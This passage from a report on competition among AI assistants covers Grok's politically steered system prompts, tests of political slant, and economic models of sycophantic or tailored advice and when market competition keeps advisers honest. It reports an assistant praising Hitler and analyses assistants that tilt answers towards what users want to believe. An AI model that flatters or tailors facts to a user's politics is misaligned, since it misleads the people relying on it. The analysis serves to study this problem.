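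Companion apps have the stronger motive, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they capture their typical user. De Freitas and colleagues report that the apps lose many users over time, and 108 of the 439 people whom Zhang and colleagues reached a year later had stopped using Character.AI. The true share is probably higher, because people who quit an app are less likely to answer a second survey about it. Those who had used it most intensively were much more likely to have stayed, while using it mainly for companionship made no clear difference. If the apps do capture some users, it is most likely these heavy users, and an average across all users would hide it.

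## Grok and politically positioned assistants

OpenAI's menu of personalities has no political setting. xAI has gone further than the other main providers in giving its assistant, Grok, a political position, although xAI's owner, Elon Musk, describes Grok as committed to "political neutrality". Grok is therefore a useful test of whether competition leads providers to give their assistants opposing political slants.

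### How xAI changed Grok's answers

Grok initially leaned left. The researcher David Rozado gave eleven political questionnaires to 24 models, and most, including Grok, came out left of centre, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. The lean appeared only after companies had trained the models on example answers. Musk and his supporters complained that Grok was too "woke".

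xAI responded in 2025 mainly by rewording Grok's system prompt. The *New York Times* recreated earlier versions of Grok from the prompts xAI had used on different dates and asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* follows one question, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In mid-May, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, provided that it could substantiate them, as Fortune (2025) reports. Grok now answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

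That month Grok also praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction, then restored it on July 15.

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, the changes had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* describes later changes that brought Grok back closer to neutral. Musk could move many answers in a few days by changing a few sentences, but he could not precisely control how they moved.

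xAI also offered businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. On the same questions, its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of the public version's slant therefore came from xAI's instructions and not from the underlying model.

### How the companies' models compare

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant, but less strongly than Republicans. Raters saw OpenAI's models as furthest left and xAI's as second, while their ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from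 neutral. The study appeared in May 2025, before the July changes to Grok.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested whether people on both sides of an issue approve of the same answer. They showed 7,434 Americans unlabelled answers on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control, and converted their approval to a scale that can be read as 0 to 100. Liberals gave GPT-5.4's ordinary answers 72 and conservatives 60, a gap of 12 points. The gap was 10 points for Meta's Llama, 7 for Gemini and 6 for Claude, but only 1 for Grok 4.1.

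Liberals gave Grok 61 and conservatives gave it 60, but this small gap doesn't mean that both sides liked its answers. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The gap is also small only on average, since Grok's answers pleased liberals much more on abortion and conservatives much more on deportation.

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* counted the left- and right-leaning arguments in models' answers to questions based on Westwood and colleagues' work (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in most answers, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. Even Grok gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

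#### Forcing a model to pick a candidate

A test before the 2026 American midterm elections found a much larger contrast. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. It told them to name one candidate without hedging and let them search the web. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when GPT chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat 1,082 times out of 1,111 (97%), while Grok chose the Republican 952 times out of 1,038 (92%). Each model also refused to answer more than 300 times.

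When a model must choose one candidate, even a slight lean can produce nearly unanimous results. A model that rated the Democrat 51 and the Republican 49 in every race would pick the Democrat every time. The figures therefore show the direction of each model's lean, but not its size.

Grok's choices also seem to have depended on what it found online. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. With search on, Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). A model can acquire a slant from the sources it chooses, even if it summarizes each one accurately.

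Convovo tested the versions that companies sell to software developers. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI said the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Parikh later used simple prompts to get recommendations from the apps, and that these recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. Few ordinary users would make that effort.

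| Test | What it measured | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison | Slant that readers saw | Furthest left | Close to neutral | Second furthest left |
| Stray and colleagues | Liberals' approval minus conservatives' | 12 points | 7 points | 1 point |
| Schaul | Arguments in answers | Mostly left only | Mostly both sides | More left than right |
| 林 | Candidate named when forced | Democrat, 97% | Not tested | Republican, 92% |

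#### Why questionnaires and readers can disagree

In a political questionnaire, a model agrees or disagrees with statements such as "the rich should pay more tax", and its score is compared with the centre of the scale. People rarely use an assistant this way. A model may score as left-wing when forced to agree or disagree, yet give both sides when someone asks an ordinary question about tax. The centre of the scale also depends on which statements the designer chose, so a score at the centre is not necessarily neutral.

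A single score can also hide opposite leanings. Grok's answers moved right on economics and left on some social issues in the same month, changes that would partly cancel out in an average. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring several dimensions separately.

Readers' ratings come closer to ordinary use, but they depend on who the readers are. In Westwood and colleagues' study, a model from Alibaba argued against the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers reasonably judged the answer left-leaning. Readers might also see a slant in an accurate statement that embarrasses their party. Hall acknowledges that the answers people find neutral may not be the correct ones.

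The tests show that models lean politically and that Grok can lean differently from its rivals, but not that assistants make opposite factual errors. The questions mostly concern values, which have no correct answer, so neither method measures slant in the strict sense of a departure from the evidence.

### What decides a model's slant?

Most companies would probably choose balanced answers if their only aim were to give users what they wanted. Stray and colleagues also had GPT write answers that argued for one side, and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. One-sided answers scored about 75 with the side they favoured and 47 or 48 with the other. Balanced answers scored 69 with liberals and 68 with conservatives. Switching from balanced to one-sided answers therefore gains about 6 points with one group and loses about 21 with the other, so it raises average approval only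 if at least 78% of users are on the favoured side.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI would gain by replacing GPT's ordinary answers with balanced ones. Approval would fall 3 points among liberals and rise 8 among conservatives, so average approval would rise unless more than 73% of users were liberal. GPT's lean therefore looks more like a by-product of training than a successful attempt to please a mass audience. This fits Westwood and colleagues' finding that people trusted answers more, and said they would be more likely to use the model, when the researchers had told it to be neutral.

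However, we can't tell from average approval which assistant people would choose. A conservative who rates a conservative answer 74, a balanced one 68 and GPT's usual answer 60 might prefer a conservative assistant to the other two. A company with few users could build a business on such people. But a balanced rival would already offer them more than half of the improvement over GPT, and it would please liberals too. Balance lowers approval more on some subjects, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side.

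Musk's views explain the timing of Grok's changes better than demand does. Some of the changes came within weeks of his complaints, and the version for businesses did not have them. Among American newspapers, by contrast, owners explained little of the variation in slant. A newspaper owner has to persuade or replace journalists to change the paper's slant, while Musk needed only a new system prompt. Still, Grok's public version serves people on X, many of whom may share Musk's views, so the changes could have pleased them too. Data on whether users stayed longer or left after each change would help separate these explanations, but xAI has not released any that the published tests could use.

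The American government is also a large buyer of AI. In July 2025 the White House required contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI, and President Trump's order says models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". According to Stray and colleagues, AI companies responded by tuning their models to do well on tests of neutrality. Hall points out in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the government had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias. Officials could therefore treat "neutral" as meaning "closer to our views", and some Democrats feared the order would tilt AI to the right.

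The order does not seem to have removed the lean, since tests in 2026 still found one in OpenAI's models. The lean may have shrunk, but the 2026 tests differ too much from the 2025 ones to show whether it did. A company could also satisfy the government by selling it a version with separate instructions, much as xAI did for businesses, and leave the public version unchanged.

### Do people choose assistants by politics?

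Opposing slants can divide the public only if people with different politics use different assistants. The tests above don't show this happening, because they measure how models answer and how people rate unlabelled answers, not which assistants Democrats and Republicans use. Many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, which suggests that politics can make users leave, but they were reacting to a contract, not to slanted answers. Politics may also be a minor reason for choosing an assistant. In a Pew survey that Сизов cites, only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for information about the elections.

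The closest evidence on what people would choose comes from a news app. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) used AI to rewrite Associated Press stories in several styles. For ten days, the 3,478 Americans who downloaded the app earned a dollar for each day they read at least three articles. One group could choose from styles that included Liberal and Conservative. A second group had a Facts Only style instead of the political ones, and a third got a single style without knowing others existed.

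When political versions were available, Democrats spent 24% of their reading time on the Liberal one and Republicans spent 25% on the Conservative one. Hardly any used the political versions to see the other side's view. The Regular version got the most reading time, 37% of the total, but some people may have read it only because it was the default. In the second group, people had to select Facts Only themselves, and they spent 46% of their time on it. It was the favourite of both Democrats and Republicans.

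These results suggest that most people don't want slanted news when they can choose openly, though a sizeable minority does. They don't show how many partisans would give up a like-minded version for a factual one, because no group had both options. The political versions were also mild, changing wording and emphasis but keeping the main facts. People who compared one with the Regular version identified the slant only about 70% of the time. That may be why Chopra and colleagues found no effect on political polarization.

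The third group's results are further evidence that use can be a poor guide to what readers value. After the payments stopped, people in this group read about as much whichever style of news they had, but those with slanted or negative news were less satisfied.

### When an assistant is rewarded for pleasing

An assistant with no fixed politics can also give politically slanted advice. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI adviser that knows more than the user about some fact that matters to her. Its objective gives weight to both accuracy and how well off she feels, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe. Egorov and Sonin treat a person's beliefs and wishes as separate, whereas in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model newspapers slant towards what readers already believe.

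To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a higher minimum wage will eliminate either 4,000 or 12,000 jobs in a city, with equal probability, and the assistant knows which. A supporter of the policy wants the answer to be zero, and an opponent wants it to be 16,000. If the assistant tells each user the number halfway between the truth and what that user wants, it gives the following answers.

| True job losses | Answer to the supporter | Answer to the opponent |
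|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 12,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |

Naive users take these answers at face value, mistaking the assistant's accommodation for information. The supporter and the opponent both started out expecting 8,000 lost jobs on average, but whatever the true number is, their estimates end up 8,000 jobs apart because the assistant accommodates their different political preferences.

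A sophisticated supporter knows about the tilt and can work out that 2,000 means 4,000. If every answer were an exact number, she would lose nothing. But assistants often answer in words such as "modest" or "significant", which she has to interpret. Suppose her interpretation is typically off by 2,000 jobs (one standard deviation of a bell curve). Honest answers for good and bad news would be 8,000 jobs apart, and she would mistake one for the other about 2% of the time. The tilted answers are only 4,000 apart, so she makes this mistake about 16% of the time. She therefore learns less from the tilted answers, even though she corrects for the tilt.

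More broadly, the adviser's messages in Egorov and Sonin's model respond less to the facts. Egorov and Sonin also find that as users become more sophisticated, they may interpret advice better but receive worse advice, so teaching people to discount flattery could have a downside. Users in the model who start out better informed get more informative and less slanted answers.

The distortion matters most when people's wishes and beliefs differ. A supporter who is sure that few jobs will be lost needs little reassurance, so the adviser gains little by tilting its answer. A supporter who fears heavy losses would be much happier with good news, and hearing it would change what she thinks. In this model, the doubtful supporter is therefore at greater risk, although discussions of echo chambers usually focus on people whose views and wishes already agree.

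Experiments support parts of this account. The 2026 experiment *AI-Supported Information Seeking* varied the slant of the information and the amount of flattery in AI answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order. Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. Both had less effect on people who already knew about the system. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that a mildly sycophantic assistant still moved people away from their initial leanings, probably because it also gave them useful information. The naive users in the example above don't get this benefit because they already know which outcomes are possible.

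### Two routes to polarization

Rival assistants could polarize people by taking different sides. Supporters of the minimum wage would use one that reported low job losses, and opponents would use one that reported high losses. This would require companies to keep opposing slants and users to choose the assistant that matched their views. Grok's picks when forced to choose in elections show that companies could do this, but evidence is missing that users would choose this way. People could still protect themselves by comparing assistants, as they can with newspapers. Hall told Harrison that a choice of politically different models might leave people feeling less coerced, but he also asked whether it was good for them to hear only what they already believed.

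A single assistant could produce the same division by giving each user a different answer, without anyone switching assistants. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) described most models as generic, with diplomatic answers meant for everyone, and warned that personalized models might flatter users' preconceptions. Assistants that remember past conversations can now often infer a user's politics without asking.

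The approval scores from Stray and colleagues show why a company might be tempted to match its assistant's answers to each user's politics. A balanced answer scored 68 or 69 with each side. An assistant that knew each user's side could score about 75 with both by giving liberals the liberal answer and conservatives the conservative one. It would avoid the 21-point loss that makes an openly slanted assistant unattractive to a mass audience. A new competitor would face the same temptation, so its entry would not necessarily make any assistant's answers more balanced.

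To detect such tailoring, a government buyer would have to ask the same question while professing different views. Egorov and Sonin propose varying a user's stated preferences and beliefs separately. An examiner could pose as a supporter of the minimum wage who expects heavy job losses, then as one who expects few, and repeat both requests as an opponent. The differences between the answers would help show how much the assistant responds to the facts and how much to the person asking, even if the examiner doesn't know how many jobs would actually be lost.

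## When competition forces honest AI advice: formal models and their conditions

In most of the cases so far, a new competitor faced the same temptations as the companies already in the market. In some formal models, however, competition produces honest advice even though no company wants to give it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that biased advisers can keep each other honest if they are biased in different directions.

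### Assistants built by drug makers

Their leading example is a doctor who consults assistants built or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover, but it also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each sell a drug, and of every 100 patients, 60 do better on A's and 40 on B's. The assistants can tell which patient needs which drug, but the doctor can't. The doctor and both companies each get 1 point when a patient gets the right drug, and a company gets 3 more points each time the doctor prescribes its drug. These numbers are invented. The table shows average points per patient.

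| What the doctor hears | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful, so she always prescribes A | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| B's assistant steers 30 of A's patients to B | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| The truth | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

If neither assistant is informative, B can raise its average from 0.6 to 2.2 by telling the truth. It gains even more by also steering 30 of A's patients to its own drug. The doctor would still follow this advice, because B's drug is right for 40 of the 70 patients who would get it. But then A can raise its average from 1.6 to 2.8 by telling her the truth. Once both assistants are truthful, neither company can mislead her alone, since she can rely on the other.

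At least one of the companies always has a reason to correct bad advice. Every prescription gives the 3-point bonus to exactly one of them, so the average of their two scores is the doctor's score plus 1.5. If honest advice would make the doctor better off, it would also raise that average, so at least one company would gain from supplying it.

### The general condition

In the general model, each company commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its assistant replies at every point in a conversation. Releasing a trained model is one such commitment. The user knows how the assistants behave, questions them and then acts. Each company's gain depends on her action and the facts, not on whose assistant she used.

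Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the values of the same outcome to the k companies. Collina and colleagues assume that there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, for which

u(a, y) ≈ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c

The two sides may differ by at most ε for any action and any set of facts. In the drug company example, both weights are one half, c is −1.5 and ε is zero. Some weighted mix of the companies' interests must come close to the user's, but no single company has to share her interests.

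Under this condition, the user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an assistant that cared only about her, losing at most 2ε. If she consults all the assistants, the proof also requires that an honest one could tell her exactly what to do. Collina and colleagues prove a looser guarantee for a user who sometimes chooses the worse option by mistake.

The guarantee is simplest for a user who tests every assistant and then picks one, as a hospital might before signing a contract. If the hospital picks the assistant whose advice leads to the best results on average, the 2ε limit holds without any assumption about how much an honest assistant could convey. Any company could win the contract by offering the most helpful assistant possible, and the averaging argument implies that at least one company would want to do so.

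The companies must also respond to each other, because two opposed sources may not inform a user if each ignores the other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, when two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor, thinking only of the judge, tells her nothing, because she would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones identically. Half of that group is guilty, and the judge acquits them all because she acquits when in doubt. She reaches the right verdict in two thirds of cases, no more often than if she had convicted everyone without listening. A prosecutor who anticipated the defence's strategy would have gained by pointing out the guilty defendants in the group.

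### Many users with different interests

The first paper models a single user. Its sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), models many users and examines whether it matters that a company can give each of them a different assistant.

Suppose two shopkeepers are each looking for a supplier, and only one of ten suppliers is good. Choosing the good one is worth 1 to a shopkeeper, choosing a bad one is worth 0, and keeping her present supplier is worth 0.2. Without advice, she keeps her present supplier, since a random choice is worth only 0.1 on average. Company 1 gains 1 if the first shopkeeper chooses the good supplier, but 3 if the second shopkeeper keeps her present one. Company 2 gains 1 if the second shopkeeper chooses the good supplier, but 3 if the first keeps her present one.

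If each company must offer one public model to everyone, it can't inform one shopkeeper without informing the other. A company that revealed the good supplier would gain 1 and give up 3. So both companies withhold the information and earn 3 each, and the shopkeepers learn nothing. The example follows one in the paper, which proves that a public model can leave every user with almost none of the benefit that honest advice would bring.

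With personalized models, Company 1 can inform only the first shopkeeper, which would bring it 4 if its rival stayed silent. Company 2 informs only the second. Both shopkeepers then find the good supplier, and each company ends up with 1. Competing for each customer separately has made the companies worse off and the customers better off.

Collina and colleagues prove this more generally. They assume that each company's gains are a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's interests are close to a weighted mix of the parts that concern her. With personalized models, every user then does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew what all the companies know. This guarantee still holds for existing users if a new user joins whose interests don't fit the condition, whereas with public models one new user can ruin the advice everyone else gets.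 Public models are safe under a stricter condition, which is that each company's interests are a mix of its users' interests and the company can reveal everything it knows.

This view of personalization is more favourable than in the earlier sections. In Egorov and Sonin's model, an assistant that knows a naive user's hopes misleads her, whereas the shopkeepers know how useful each assistant is to them. Personalization makes companies compete harder to meet each user's criteria for choosing an assistant. That helps her if she chooses by results, but if she chooses by how the answer feels, it makes flattery easier to tailor to her.

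### Tests on opinion surveys

A mix of real models could come close to what people want if every company aims at users' interests and misses in its own way, so that the errors average out. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many models this would take. With five possible actions and four possible states of the world, it would take about 335 independent models to be 95% sure that their simple average was within 0.1 of the user's interests on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is cautious, and a well-chosen weighted mix should need fewer models. But there are only about seven main providers, and their errors are unlikely to be independent if they all train on similar signals of approval.

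Both papers looked for such mixes by comparing people's and language models' answers to the same questions in Pew surveys of American opinion. In the first, the best weighted mix of up to nine models matched individual respondents more closely than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match. In a separate test on film ratings, a weighted mix of 100 versions of one model cut the error by more than 70% compared with the best single version, while a plain average did worse than that version. The weights therefore matter, and in practice nobody would know the right ones, but the theory only requires that they exist.

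The sequel treated demographic groups as the users. Mixes of models again fitted them better than single models did, but some groups were harder to match than others. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match.

The stricter condition for public models was much harder to meet. The possible loss under the guarantee grows with a multiplier that measures how badly the models cover a group. For the worst-covered political group, the multiplier was about 7 with the best single model and more than 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two models to a single one reduced the multiplier by orders of magnitude, which supports the idea that variety among providers protects users.

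These tests cover only part of what the theory requires. They measure average error, whereas the theorems depend on the worst case. They also use a model's survey answers as a proxy for its company's interests, which can be quite different. For example, a model may give liberal answers even though its maker earns nothing when users act on them. The surveys also could not detect a shared tendency to flatter, because the models were answering a questionnaire rather than a person hoping for a particular answer.

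### Why the guarantee may not cover flattery

The café owner's case illustrates both ways the guarantee fails. Suppose that 40 of every 100 café plans are sound, and that the assistants can tell which. An owner gains 10 points by opening a sound café, loses 10 by opening an unsound one, and scores zero by not opening. With honest advice, owners average 4 points.

Each assistant has a sponsor that shares the owner's gains and losses but gets an extra 12 points if she makes the choice it prefers. One sponsor, an equipment supplier, wants her to open, and the other, a bank, wants her to leave her savings on deposit. Exactly one of them gets the bonus whichever she chooses, so their biases cancel exactly, as the drug companies' did. If she judges assistants by how her decisions turn out, competition gives her honest advice.

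Now suppose she picks the most encouraging assistant and believes it. The supplier's assistant tells everyone to open, and owners lose 2 points on average. The bank gains nothing by offering a truthful assistant, because it would discourage 60 owners in 100, and those 60 would all use the supplier's instead. The guarantee fails because of how she chooses, even though the condition on the companies' interests still holds perfectly.

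In the second failure, she again judges by results, but the bank is replaced by a landlord who also gets 12 points if she opens. Both assistants might endorse the 40 sound plans and 40 of the 60 unsound ones. Half the cafés that open would then fail, and owners would average zero, no worse than if they ignored the advice and never opened. Each sponsor would average 9.6 points. A sponsor that switched to honesty would win over every owner, but only 40 in 100 would open and its average would fall to 8.8, so neither sponsor switches.

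| Sponsors | How the owner chooses | Owner's average in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and bank | By results | 4 |
| Supplier and bank | By encouragement | −2 |
| Supplier and landlord | By results | 0 or 4 |

The last row has two values because honesty is also an equilibrium there. If both assistants were truthful, neither sponsor could mislead her on its own. But nothing pushes the market towards that outcome, and both sponsors prefer the other equilibrium. Adding a third sponsor with the same interest in opening would not change this, but adding a bank would, because the bank could raise its own average from 2.4 to 11.2 by telling owners the truth.

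The formula shows why more companies of the same kind don't help. If every company's interest is the user's interest u plus the same bonus b for flattery, then

w₁(u + b) + … + wₖ(u + b) = u + b

The bonus is still there whatever the weights and however many companies there are.

Which failure is the bigger danger for AI assistants depends on how companies earn their money. In Collina and colleagues' model, a company gains nothing from use alone, while real AI companies gain a great deal. This would favour honesty if users chose by results. The landlord, for example, would switch to truthful advice if he earned enough from each owner who used his assistant. But if users choose by how a conversation feels, the same income gives every company a reason to flatter. The experiments described earlier suggest that many users choose this way in personal matters, and every model in Conlon and Schwardmann's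 scan leaned towards the user, as one would expect if companies shared the bias.

Fixed political slants fit the hopeful model better. When forced to choose candidates, OpenAI's and xAI's models picked opposite parties, so each company's assistant might expose what the other left out. But a voter seldom finds out which assistant gave her the better advice.

### When everyone is well informed about different things

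A market can give each person the information she wants and still serve the public badly. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) models competing news sources whose audience chooses information rationally. Competition makes the sources specialize, so they provide less information on matters of common interest and more on matters where people's preferences differ.

Suppose a town must vote on a new hospital. Everyone wants to know whether the builder is competent, but residents of the north and south disagree about where to build it. A single newspaper would have reason to cover the builder, since all its readers care about that. With several newspapers, one might tell northerners what each site would mean for them, and another might do the same for southerners. Readers would learn more about how the plan affects them, but fewer would know whether the builder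 could finish it.

Perego and Yuksel find that policy outcomes become less efficient as the market becomes more competitive. In their 2018 draft, they describe the result as disagreement that grows with competition. The harm arises because readers decide together, so each reader's choice of news affects the result for everyone. It occurs even though readers in this model don't enjoy flattery or misjudge their sources. Collina and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this harm because it applies to people whose decisions affect only themselves.

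Rational readers may also get worse information when outlets try to soften price competition. In *Manufactured Ignorance* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2025), outlets deliberately make their reporting less informative so that readers find them less interchangeable. Readers in this model have no prior bias either.

### Better models, worse service

Progress in AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) describes a market in which better models leave more users with a wrong answer.

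Three companies each give users a yes or a no. "Yes" is right for 60% of users and "no" for 40%, and at first the models can't tell users apart. Each user goes to a company that gets her answer right, if there is one, and companies want as many users as possible. If all three said yes, each would have at most a third of the market. One of them could do better by saying no and winning the 40% for whom that is right. Every user would then have a company that answers her correctly, although the best single model would be wrong for 40% of users.

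If the models improve, they might sort users into two equal groups, with "no" right for 60% of the first and "yes" right for 80% of the second. The best single model is then wrong for only 30% of people. In the first group, companies still offer both answers. In the second, a company that said no would win just 20% of users, less than the third it gets by agreeing with its rivals. All three therefore say yes, and no company gives the right answer to the remaining 20% of that group, who make up a tenth of all users.

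With two possible answers and m companies, no company gives the minority answer if fewer than one user in m needs it. A sixth company would bring back the missing "no" in this example, since a fifth of the group needs it and a fifth is more than a sixth. Similarly, in the earlier example of delayed harm, a candid assistant became profitable only once there were enough companies.

Adding a model can help users less than adding a company. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two platforms each choose which model to offer. With two models available, the platforms choose different ones, and users' average welfare is 0.85. When a third model that suits most users well becomes available, both platforms switch to it. Average welfare falls to 0.84 because the users whom the old models served best can no longer get them.

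Jagadeesan and colleagues assume in their example that users know which company is right for them. This makes sense for a service users can try, such as a music recommender. But someone who hears "yes" from two assistants and "no" from a third about her café learns only that they disagree. In *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025), users can also recognise accurate predictions, and competition usually works very well. In the paper's experiments, welfare reached its maximum with only a few firms. How much these markets help people therefore depends heavily on whether users can recognise a right answer.

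### When another competitor helps

Together, the models suggest that another company entering the market makes advice more honest under three conditions. Users must eventually see how the advice turned out, they or someone they trust must compare assistants by those results, and the new company must gain from correcting its rivals. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of question.

| Question | Can users check the outcome? | Can they compare assistants? | Are the companies' biases opposed? |
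|---|---|---|---|
| Does this code work? | Usually within minutes | Easily | Matters little |
| Which drug should this patient have? | Over many patients | A hospital can | Yes, if all the makers compete |
| Will a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Rarely | Only by comparing arguments | Partly |
| Should I open this café? | Months later, if at all | Hardly, from one case | Probably not |

The second condition is the easiest for outsiders to improve. One café owner who follows an assistant's advice and succeeds has learned little, because in the supplier and landlord example half the cafés that opened on bad advice succeeded too. Pooling results would help, since five cafés that opened on bad advice would all succeed only 3% of the time. Real cafés also fail for reasons no assistant could foresee, so judging the advice would take many more cases than a single owner could collect, but a consumer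 organisation could collect them.

Opposed biases are harder to arrange. A drug company has an obvious reason to expose a rival's bad prescription, but no AI company currently makes money when someone decides not to open a café that would likely fail. A new assistant would be more likely to warn that person if its maker lost money when the café failed.

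## What firms are paid for and liable for: advertising, subscriptions and lawsuits

Whether a company gains by making its assistant slightly more agreeable depends on who pays for the assistant and who can hold the company liable for harm. Newspapers have long earned money from both advertising and sales to readers, and economists have studied how the mix affects what they print.

### Advertising and the press

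*What Do the Papers Sell?* (Ellman and Germano, 2006) assumes that all readers want accurate news, so advertising is the main source of slant in its model. Advertisers want readers who are in a mood to buy. A car maker gains less from advertising in a paper that reports frankly on global warming, and a cosmetics company gains less from one that covers animal testing. Rival advertisers don't offset each other's influence, because they sell similar products. For example, a report that puts people off smoking hurts every tobacco company.

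Suppose full coverage of global warming is worth $6 a year to each reader. Advertisers pay a paper $15 per reader if it barely covers the subject and $8 if it covers it fully. The table uses these invented numbers to show a paper's earnings divided by the number of readers in the city.

| Situation | Barely covers the subject | Covers it fully |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | $15.00 | $14.00 |
| One rival, which barely covers it | $7.50 | $14.00 |
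| The same rival, and advertisers boycott full coverage | $7.50 | $6.00 |

A newspaper without a rival barely covers the subject, because full coverage would lose it $7 in advertising and gain it only $6 from readers. Two newspapers that both barely cover it split the readers and give their copies away, since each reader brings in $15 of advertising. If one switched to full coverage, it would attract every reader even at a price of almost $6. Its rival would have to follow, and readers would then get full coverage from both newspapers for free. Competition improves coverage here because advertising makes readers too valuable to lose.

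Advertisers can undo this by threatening to leave any paper that covers the subject fully. Ellman and Germano give two examples. Chrysler told the editors of 100 papers and magazines to warn it in advance about articles on sexual, political or social issues. NBC lost Coca-Cola's contracts in 1970 after a documentary on the company's treatment of workers in Florida, and stopped making documentaries on controversial domestic issues that involved important advertisers.

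Advertising can also pull newspapers towards the political centre, as Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac showed in a 2001 model that Ellman and Germano describe. In the earlier model of two paid assistants, when a full mismatch costs a user $12 a month, companies at opposite ends charge $12. If each user also brings in $3 of advertising, competition cuts the price to $9 and the companies stay where they are. If each user brings in $15, the price falls to zero and can't fall further. Staying far apart then no longer lets the companies charge more, so both move to the middle to win more users. When two newspapers do the same, their readers can no longer compare opposing accounts.

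In *Newspapers and Parties*, Petrova (2011) found that advertising had a more welcome effect on the American press in the late nineteenth century, when many papers depended on political parties. Papers were more likely to be independent of parties where advertising revenue was higher, because it gave them another source of income.

Advertising therefore has no single effect on honesty. The benefit in Ellman and Germano's model depends on readers choosing newspapers for their accuracy. If people choose an assistant because it agrees with them, more advertising revenue per user increases the reward for agreement. Advertisers may also share an interest in having assistants encourage users. For example, sellers of espresso machines, shop fittings and business insurance all lose potential sales if an assistant talks the café owner out of opening her café.

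### Advertisements in ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that advertisements will not influence answers, that they will be labelled and separate, and that advertisers will not see conversations. It also promises that users will always have a way to avoid advertisements, including a paid tier without them, and says that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

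In February, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on American adults who used the free tier or Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. Free users could turn advertisements off if they accepted fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI chose each advertisement based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to advertisements. It showed none near topics such as health, mental health or politics.

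By the end of August, ChatGPT advertising was earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though the last figure may be a seasonal peak. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Advertising therefore supplied roughly 4% to 6% of revenue, or $2 to $3 a year for each weekly user.

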